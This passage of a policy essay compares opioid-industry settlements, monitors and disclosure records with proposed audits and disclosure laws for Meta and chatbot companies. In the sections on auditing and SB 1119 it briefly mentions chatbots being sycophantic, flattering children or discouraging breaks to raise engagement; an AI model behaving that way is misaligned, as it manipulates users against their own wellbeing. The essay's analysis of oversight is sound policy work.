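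The agreement suited the crime of 2007, making false claims about addiction. Purdue's later crimes mostly concerned which doctors it marketed to and what it told the DEA. The agreement required written policies on paying doctors as speakers, but the payments to two doctors covered by Purdue's plea with the U.S. Department of Justice began in June 2009, while the agreement was in force.

Most of the warnings about the Nevada doctor came while the agreement was in force. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charges, a third report in July 2010 described a patient whom the doctor had put on five 80-milligram tablets a day. In April 2011 two senior Purdue employees told the DEA that the reporting programme was designed to stop the company from marketing to such doctors. Purdue vouched for the programme again in about October 2011, the same month it told its representatives to resume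 visiting the Nevada doctor. The charges also allege that executives gave Purdue's board sales figures for each doctor on the do-not-visit list, and that these doctors together brought in more than $100 million a year. If so, an auditor could have found the necessary evidence in a report to the board.

The inspector general's office could have asked for the abuse reports, since it had the power to inspect Purdue's records and interview any employee who agreed to talk. Purdue's admissions don't show whether the office requested them, but a broad right of access does little good if monitors don't know which records to ask for.

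The penalties were also small. Purdue would have owed $2,500 a day for failing to hire a reviewer or run a required programme, and $5,000 for each false certification. A full year of the daily penalty comes to $912,500, less than 1 percent of what the doctors on the do-not-visit list allegedly brought in. The inspector general can impose a much heavier penalty by excluding a company from federal health programmes, but exclusion can destroy the company and cut off patients who need its drugs. The 2020 plea agreement allowed Purdue to withdraw its guilty plea if the inspector general excluded its successor.

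The government still uses corporate integrity agreements. McKinsey signed one with the HHS Office of Inspector General over its work for Purdue (*Corporate Integrity Agreement with McKinsey & Company, Inc. United States*).

### Pay bans and shared data in later opioid settlements

Later settlements restricted how companies sold opioids. Janssen (Johnson & Johnson's drug business), Teva, Allergan and Mallinckrodt agreed to stop tying pay to the volume of opioids sold and accepted strict limits on promotion. Janssen and Allergan also agreed to stay out of the opioid business for ten years. Mallinckrodt, which continued to sell generic opioids, accepted an independent monitor. In October 2020, Purdue Pharma said it had ended opioid promotion, eliminated its sales force and accepted a court order that included a monitor.

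A ban on volume-based pay is much easier to audit than Purdue's 2007 promise that its bonuses would not "inappropriately" motivate staff. An auditor can check whether a bonus formula includes sales volume, but people can disagree about which motivation is inappropriate. Purdue's reviewer was supposed to examine its pay system twice, and Purdue was still paying representatives by volume in 2014.

The three largest drug wholesalers agreed to send their order data to an independent clearinghouse so each could see a pharmacy's total purchases. They also agreed to keep sales staff out of decisions about suspicious orders. Both terms address problems that had occurred at Mallinckrodt.

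There is little evidence on whether these terms worked, and no published study appears to have isolated the effect of a monitor or a pay ban. The US opioid prescribing rate fell by nearly half between 2012 and 2020, so most of the decline came before the terms took effect. Some pharmacists have complained that wholesalers' stricter limits now block orders for legitimate patients. This suggests that the wholesalers changed their behaviour, but not that fewer people died. A monitor's finding that a company kept its promises is weak evidence of safety if the company had given up the business in question.

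### The auditor in the Meta settlement

The most detailed plan for auditing a company over engagement comes from a social media case. In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over harm to children. On 26 August, in the second week, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours*, 2026). The two sides had argued that the process was fair because experienced lawyers had fought the case for years (Oregon Department of Justice, *Joint Motion for Entry*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, of which roughly $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and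 Snap accept similar obligations.

By default, teenagers get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and can't use either between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messaging. Only a parent can lift these limits. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Meta must also respond within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

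An independent auditor will check compliance, under terms that improve on Purdue's in several ways:

| | Purdue, 2007 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Purdue, subject to government veto | Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general, who must agree |
| What the auditor examines | 125 sampled records a year, and written policies twice in five years | Raw data, internal documents and communications, systems and staff |
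| What follows a bad finding | Purdue sends the government its response and a plan | Meta must write a plan to correct a "material weakness"; other recommendations are not binding |
| Term | 5 years | 10 years |

The auditor can also take concerns directly to the committee, whose members must come from both parties. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) expects the auditor and the states to assess both whether Meta has introduced the new features and whether they work.

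Access to raw data matters because a company's own summary can be wrong. *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge ordered Meta to give the plaintiffs updated figures for time spent on its apps, after the states argued that Meta had skewed the numbers downward. The order doesn't establish that Meta meant to mislead anyone, but an auditor with only the original figures could not have recalculated them.

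### Criticisms of the Meta settlement

The auditor may see what is "reasonably relevant and sufficient" to evaluate how Meta carries out the settlement's terms, which mostly concern time limits, notifications, age checks and content. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that the terms don't address infinite scrolling. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, objected in *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* that Meta had agreed to restrict access and offer optional features instead of fixing engagement-driven design. If an auditor asked for a growth team's targets or bonus rules, Meta could answer that no term of the settlement concerns them. Purdue's reviewer had the same problem with the lists of doctors. An auditor could reply to Meta that judging whether a reminder to take a break works requires seeing what other teams are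 doing to bring teenagers back, and the states' interest in efficacy would support that argument.

The settlement also sets numerical limits for some things, but not for the harm itself. Commercial age checks, for example, may mistake no more than 3 percent of 13-to-15-year-olds for adults. For teenagers' exposure to harmful experiences, Meta has to "regularly evaluate the prevalence", which it could do even as the prevalence rose. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, called for "effectiveness obligations" and for someone other than Meta to measure the harm. He is right that without such obligations, an auditor could certify full compliance in a year when nothing improved.

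Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, welcomed the auditor but noted that the states will apparently have to keep its reports confidential. Parents could read in a public summary that Meta had complied and still lack the figures they would need to judge the risk to their own child.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the settlement's age checks threaten the anonymity of every user, adults included, and that Meta will have to collect and keep more information about teenagers, partly to supply the auditor (EFF, 2026). The attorneys general did not promise to keep that information out of their own investigations. This privacy objection would be stronger for chatbots, because the records include people's private conversations. But it is more an objection to how an auditor works than to having one. Most checks on engagement targets need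 totals, not names, and an auditor can run the calculations on the company's own computers and take away only the results. A settlement could also forbid the states to use audit data for any purpose other than the audit.

Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join. New Mexico had less reason to compromise than most states because it had already won a verdict against Meta. Earlier in August, a court there had also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people.

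Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, replies to the critics that neither side gets everything it wants from a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. That is a fair defence of the states' bargain, but it doesn't address what the auditor will be able to detect. Not all advocacy groups were dissatisfied. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, expected the auditor to ensure that the protections are "actually effective". The states also obtained changes within months, while a victory at trial might have led to years of appeals. Meta has six months to change its products, so the first real evidence will come in 2027.

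### Proposals for monitors and pay at chatbot companies

In May 2026 Chapman and colleagues proposed remedies for courts to use in social media and chatbot cases, based on a review of nearly 100 earlier ones from technology, tobacco, pharmaceuticals and other fields. Several of the authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs suing chatbot companies, so they have an interest in strong remedies. Their plan for governing a company includes:

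- a senior compliance officer with authority across departments
- company goals that match the purpose of the remedy
- an outside monitor with the power to audit
- user surveys that someone independent of the company runs
- legal protection for outside researchers.

They are sceptical of measures that a company can satisfy without changing how it operates. They warn that training employees tends to achieve little on its own, and that damages alone are unlikely to change a company that can easily afford them. Purdue's experience supports both warnings, since neither the 2007 penalties nor the yearly training stopped its crimes.

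To align its goals with the remedy, a company would have to change what it pays employees for. Smaller bonuses for user retention can lead employees to put more effort into safety, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model. A court could go further and forbid bonuses based on time spent, messages or return visits, as the opioid settlements did for sales volume. The monitor would have to check how each bonus is calculated as well as what it is called, since a company could rename return visits "user satisfaction" and keep paying for them.

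Banning bonuses tied to sales or retention would probably achieve less at a chatbot company than at an opioid maker. Purdue's representatives earned large cash bonuses based on sales in their own territories, while the Sacklers owned the company. Many employees of AI companies hold shares or options that gain value as the number of users grows, and removing a retention bonus leaves that incentive in place. The company can also keep promoting people whose launches raised retention. A monitor should therefore look at promotions and the rules for approving a launch, where a company has more freedom to reward other things.

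Who hires the auditor also matters. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than a company's motives, but the experiment is good evidence against letting a company choose its own auditor, as Purdue did. Meta's arrangement falls between company choice and independent assignment, because Meta can refuse a candidate.

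No AI company appears to let outsiders audit its engagement targets, bonus rules or launch decisions. Government institutes and private firms test some models before release, but mainly for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI gave MIT researchers a role in its four-week trial, and in October 2025 it appointed a council of outside experts to advise it on wellbeing. Neither arrangement gave outsiders a right to inspect how OpenAI decides what to release. The 42 states investigating the company may obtain such records by subpoena, but a temporary investigation doesn't provide the yearly review that an auditor would.

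### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor looking for commercial pressure at a chatbot company needs four sets of records:

1. Every launch and every test in a given period, including versions that the company rejected and all the measures it collected for each.
2. Targets, bonus formulas and promotion decisions for the people who approve launches.
3. Every written warning from safety staff, with the name of the person who decided what to do about it.
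4. Raw usage data that the auditor can use to recalculate the company's figures.

These records need to be complete enough to compare with one another. Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes to its chatbot in a year, and in 20 cases a manager overrules a written warning. An auditor who examines 50 changes at random has about a 40 percent chance of picking any of the 20. If the auditor instead matches the full list of warnings against the full list of changes, they will find all 20, and a computer can do most of the matching.

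Legal privilege could defeat an audit. Meta's auditor has a right only to information that isn't privileged. At Purdue, the legal department decided which doctors went on the do-not-visit list, and a chatbot company could similarly route every objection to a launch through its lawyers. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a court could order product managers to keep a plain log of what they changed, which metrics changed as a result, who objected and who decided.

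With the rejected versions, the auditor can also test directly what the company prefers. The auditor looks for launches in which one candidate did better on retention and another did better on a safety measure such as sycophancy, then counts which one the company released. Suppose there were 12 such launches, and the version with higher retention won 11 of them. If the company had given both measures equal weight, so that each choice was like the toss of a coin, the chance of 11 or more would be

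(12 + 1) / 2¹² = 13 / 4,096 ≈ 0.3 percent

That would be strong evidence that the company was choosing what to launch for some reason other than safety, even if no document mentioned a retention target. It would not prove that the reason was retention, because the same versions might also have been better at mathematics or coding, as OpenAI's March 2025 update was. The auditor would need to compare the candidates' scores on those abilities and read the reasons managers recorded at the time.

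## Disclosure rules and public documents

The states apparently have to keep the Meta auditor's reports confidential, so the public can't learn from them. By contrast, the public learned about opioid companies from a federal database of payments to doctors, shipment records that newspapers went to court to obtain, and archives of company documents.

| Source | What it shows | Who can use it | How late it came |
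|---|---|---|---|
| Open Payments | Which company paid which doctor, and how much | Anyone | 6 to 18 months after a payment, but 18 years after OxyContin's launch |
| Shipment records | Which supplier sent how many pills to which pharmacy | The DEA throughout, the public since 2019 | 6 to 13 years after a shipment |
| Document archive | Targets, bonuses, internal arguments | Anyone, except for privileged papers | Often 10 years or more |

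### Payments to doctors

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010, requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report almost everything of value they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. Companies began recording payments in August 2013, and the government published the first records in September 2014 in a database called Open Payments. The government now publishes each year's payments by the end of the following June.

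Disclosure seems to have changed drug companies' payments to doctors only slightly. In a 2021 study, the marketing researchers Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda tracked payments to about 50,000 doctors related to 16 diabetes drugs. They estimated that disclosing payments cut them by 2 percent a month on average, and by less among the doctors who prescribed the most. Payments rose for 14 percent of drug-doctor pairs.

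The same researchers had found a larger response in Massachusetts, which introduced its own disclosure law in 2009. They compared doctors near the state's borders with doctors just across them, and found that prescriptions fell for all three types of drug they examined. They thought doctors had started to watch their own behaviour. But Massachusetts began restricting gifts and meals at about the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole drop.

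Few patients used the database of payments to doctors. In a national survey from autumn 2014, Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues found that 12 percent of people knew such payments were public, and 5 percent knew whether their own doctor had taken any. The database was new then, so awareness may have grown. Researchers made more use of it. A county study by Hadland and colleagues linked overdose deaths more strongly to the number of payments than to their value. *Opioid Marketing Linked to Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Jobe, 2019) applies this finding to payment limits. New Jersey limits what a doctor may receive to $10,000 a year, so at the county study's average of about $91 a payment, a doctor could accept 109 payments and stay within the limit.

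Open Payments records that a representative bought lunch, but not the sales target that prompted the visit. It covered payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, so it did not include the $959,700 that Purdue agreed to pay Practice Fusion, a software company, for its pain alert.

### The fight over shipment records

Drug makers and wholesalers must report their opioid shipments to the DEA, which stores the reports in a database called ARCOS. Each entry lists the supplier, buyer, drug, date and quantity. The DEA could therefore track opioid shipments during the epidemic, but almost nobody else could see the data. The main exception was West Virginia, where a state court had released much of that state's data, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Opioid data should be disclosed in public health lawsuit, media coalition argues*.

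In 2018 the local governments suing in Cleveland subpoenaed the DEA's national ARCOS records for 2006 to 2014 and accepted an order that kept the data secret. Motley Rice, one of their law firms, calls this the shortest route to getting anything from the DEA in *Sixth Circuit ruling regarding ARCOS data in the opioid litigation is welcome*. The records immediately helped plaintiffs find companies they hadn't known about and drop others they had sued by mistake.

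The *Washington Post* and HD Media, a newspaper company, then asked three counties for their copies of the data. Judge Polster refused to allow the release because he accepted that it could harm the companies' business and the DEA's investigations, although he had rejected very similar arguments when the plaintiffs wanted the data. On 20 June 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overturned his decision. Its opinion, *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2019), called the refusal an abuse of discretion, though one of the three judges dissented in part.

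Polster then lifted the secrecy only for shipments up to the end of 2012, according to a later Sixth Circuit order, *In re Nat'l Prescription Opiate Litig* (2019). The public could now trace 76 billion pills and see which pharmacies had received far more than their towns could use. The shipment data did not show what anyone at the supplier had thought about those deliveries.

Lentacker and colleagues ask why a crisis that left so many records lasted so long. Part of their answer is what they call "data diversion", in which companies used records meant for controlling dangerous drugs to sell more of those drugs.

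### How the document archive began

Public archives of company papers started with tobacco companies. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with cigarette makers created a depository for their documents, and Chapman and colleagues describe how the national tobacco settlement extended the idea. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) now hosts those papers.

UCSF and Johns Hopkins University launched a counterpart archive for opioid industry documents in March 2021, according to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *About the UCSF-JHU Opioid Industry Document Archive*. A month earlier, McKinsey had agreed in settlements with states to release its opioid papers. Mallinckrodt's 2021 settlement plan, negotiated in bankruptcy, added 1.4 million documents. Such terms probably appeal to both sides in a bankruptcy, since the company cannot pay everything it owes and loses little by giving up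 its old files. By 2022 the archive had 1.5 million documents, and its staff were working through more than 5 million more, according to Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Documenting Pharma’s Role in the Opioid Crisis*. Settlements with the advertising company Publicis Health and the supermarket chain Kroger led to further releases.

People outside universities use the archive too. Ed Bisch, whose 18-year-old son died of an overdose, read about the industry's "crisis playbook" in a book, then searched the archive on his phone and found a 45-page guide to handling bad publicity.

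Only the archive and court papers show how Mallinckrodt paid its account managers and what happened to the people who objected. But the archive gets a company's files only after someone has sued, and usually after the company has lost or settled, so it has none from opioid makers that avoided the courts.

### What the AI rules would reveal

Most of the disclosure rules that apply to AI companies in December 2026 are routine. The table shows whether each rule would require companies to disclose the kinds of records that mattered most in the opioid cases.

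| Rule | Engagement targets | Pay rules | Overridden objections | Who sees the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No | No | No | Public |
| California SB 1119 | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Auditor |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | No | No | No | Public for policies, the state for incidents |
| EU AI Act | No | No | No | European Commission |
| EU Digital Services Act | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Regulators and auditors |
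| Federal Trade Commission orders, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | The commission's staff |

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service and what protocols they have for conversations about suicide. The reports may contain nothing else, and the state will publish the data.

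A count of referrals is hard to interpret. If a company reports 10,000 one year and 20,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, its detection may have improved, or it may have more users. An earlier version of the bill would have required better reporting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes the July 2025 text, which would have made companies count how often the chatbot itself raised suicide. It would also have required independent audits and reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill at that stage, and the final version included none of these provisions.

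Some of them came back a year later. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, in September 2026, and that OpenAI supported it. Of the American chatbot laws described here, it addresses engagement most directly. From July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child's account will by default allow one hour per session and two hours a day, with notifications off. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively or discouraging breaks.

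An independent auditor will check all this. The first audits of existing products are due by January 2029, though companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor may see whatever documents are reasonably necessary to judge compliance. A determined auditor could ask what the model's training rewarded, in order to decide whether a company tries to stop its chatbot from discouraging users from taking breaks. But no clause mentions growth targets or bonuses, and a company could reasonably refuse to discuss them.

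The public will learn much less than the auditor. Companies only have to post a "high-level summary" of the audit. California's attorney general gets a longer summary, which a company officer vouches for, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can demand the full report "for cause", but must then keep it confidential.

An earlier version of a related bill, the California Legislature's *AB 2023*, would have provided more disclosure by creating a way for researchers to get data and requiring a yearly public report on chatbot safety. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of businesses, thanked legislators for removing another provision that would have let the attorney general share audit reports with child safety groups.

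### Frontier laws and EU duties

Laws on the most powerful AI models address a different sort of harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes the same approach. SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a weapon or a cyberattack. A thousand separate cases of dependence on a chatbot would not qualify.

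The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The accompanying code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. A developer could examine sycophancy under that heading but would not have to explain how it decides which version of a model to release.

The EU's Digital Services Act is more promising. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them. These companies must assess whether their design harms people's mental wellbeing and pay for a yearly independent audit. They must also publish versions of the assessment and the audit report, and give approved researchers access to data. Regulators can ask how a company designs and tests its algorithms. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly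 EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, which is above the threshold. But legislators wrote the law for services that carry or find other people's content, and it is unclear how far it would apply to a chatbot's own conversations with users.

### What the Federal Trade Commission asked for

The best set of questions so far came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, as Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children* reports. The orders were part of a general study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

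The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer, under oath. Among other things, it demanded:

- plans to make people chat more often or for longer, including presentations to investors
- any link the company had drawn between revenue and engagement
- minutes of use per day for the median user and for users at the 75th and 95th percentiles
- safeguards the company had considered and rejected, with the reasons
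- all documents about concerns that employees had raised over harm to users
- the job title of whoever approved each release.

With those answers, an investigator could do much of an auditor's work. The obvious omission is pay, since the order covers how many employees work on user engagement but not how their bonuses are determined.

The FTC may also keep the answers private, because it promised to report confidential business information only in combined or anonymous form. Combining the seven companies' figures would hide a good deal, since Meta's and OpenAI's would be far larger than Character Technologies'. A report could also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

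The FTC has since opened an enforcement investigation. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engagement isn't on that list. But if the FTC sues, its complaint could quote internal documents that a general study would not make public.

US securities rules require public companies to explain how they pay their top executives, often including the targets behind a bonus, unless revealing a target would cause competitive harm. If OpenAI lists its shares, investors should learn whether its chief executive earns more when more people use ChatGPT, but they would not learn this about the managers who approve launches.

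### Employees who speak out

Leaks make company documents public much faster than lawsuits do. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of the company's research to journalists and regulators in 2021, and some of it was only months old when newspapers published it.

The law protects whistleblowers unevenly. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. Someone who revealed a bonus tied to user retention would not qualify. California also has a general law protecting employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but a growth target is normally legal. From July 2027, SB 1119 will indirectly widen this protection by making it illegal for a company to let its chatbot talk children out of taking breaks. An employee who reports that conduct should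 then be covered, but one who reports the same treatment of adults might not be.

In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Health care employees who expose fraud against a federal health programme can also receive a share of what the government recovers. No public programme pays for people's conversations with ChatGPT, so engineers who work on it would take a similar risk without that incentive.

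### Whether disclosure discourages research

The main objection to all of these rules is that they penalize companies for studying the harm their products may cause. The research creates evidence against a company that could otherwise say it never knew.

Meta halted Project Mercury, its study of people who gave up Facebook and Instagram, after a pilot produced worrying results. In September 2025, former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of its virtual reality products and related subjects since 2022. Those approvals don't disprove the allegation, which concerns studies the lawyers did not want, but no court has tested the researchers' account. Chapman and colleagues cite the hearing alongside older evidence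 that tobacco companies' lawyers controlled research to protect the companies from lawsuits.

The reasoning behind the objection is sound as far as it goes. Suppose a study is worth V to a company because it would improve the product. The study has a probability p of finding serious harm. If it does, there is a probability q that the finding becomes public, which would cost the company L. The company gains from running the study only if

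V > p × q × L

Suppose V is $2 million, p is 30 percent and L is $100 million. If the chance of publication is 5 percent, the expected cost is $1.5 million, which is less than V, so the company runs the study. If a disclosure rule raises that chance to 50 percent, the expected cost is $15 million and the company cancels the study. The public then learns less than it would have without the rule.

A large enough penalty for skipping the study would change the result. If the penalty is F, the company does the study when V + F is greater than p × q × L, so here F has to exceed $13 million. SB 1119 allows penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, so the maximum penalty would exceed $13 million at just over 2,600 children. A court would still have to decide whether a missing risk assessment "affects" every child who used the chatbot.

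Chapman and colleagues propose compulsory measurement. They concede that it is harder to carry out than a simple ban, and think regulators and attorneys general can manage it better than private plaintiffs. A company could comply by running a small study with a narrow definition of harm, so they want outside experts to set common measures that let readers compare companies. Common measures would also help the more honest companies, which now look worse than competitors that publish nothing.

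Opioid shipment reports are good evidence for making disclosure compulsory. Wholesalers kept reporting their sales to the DEA through years of growing legal danger because the law required it, and those reports later helped plaintiffs sue them. But the reports, though complete, did not prevent the epidemic while only the DEA could see them.

A gentler alternative is the 2005 US law that lets hospitals report their mistakes to patient safety organisations and generally prevents plaintiffs from using those reports in court. The same protection for AI companies would probably produce more research. But it would have kept Project Mercury out of the school districts' lawsuit if Meta had reported it that way. A compromise would be to require and publish a basic set of measurements, and to protect only additional studies that a company starts voluntarily and shares with a regulator.

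### Trade secrets and private conversations

Companies have a fair claim to keep valuable information from competitors, such as the exact recipe for a reward model or plans for next year's products. A competitor would learn very little from a target such as "5 percent more daily users", and even less from last year's bonus formula.

Delaying publication can resolve much of this. When Polster first ordered the DEA to hand over shipment records, he reasoned that market data more than three years old carried no risk of competitive harm. If chatbot companies had to publish their targets, bonus rules and launch decisions after three years, the public would see the records for 2026 in 2029. Mallinckrodt's emails took more than three times as long to become public. AI products change so fast that a shorter delay would probably be enough, and regulators could see everything immediately.

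Privacy is a stronger objection, because the shipment records listed pharmacies and not patients, while chatbot conversations include people's illnesses, marriages and crimes. Removing a name doesn't always hide who is talking. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case, a federal court has already ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A future archive of chatbot company documents should leave conversations out unless the user agrees. Published counts can leave out groups small enough that someone might recognise a person in them.

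A company could also misuse the measurements. Its marketing team would see users who show signs of emotional reliance as its most loyal customers. Mallinckrodt had records showing where its pills were going, and used them to sell more pills. Any law that makes chatbot companies measure dependence should therefore forbid them to use the results for advertising, pricing or winning back former users.
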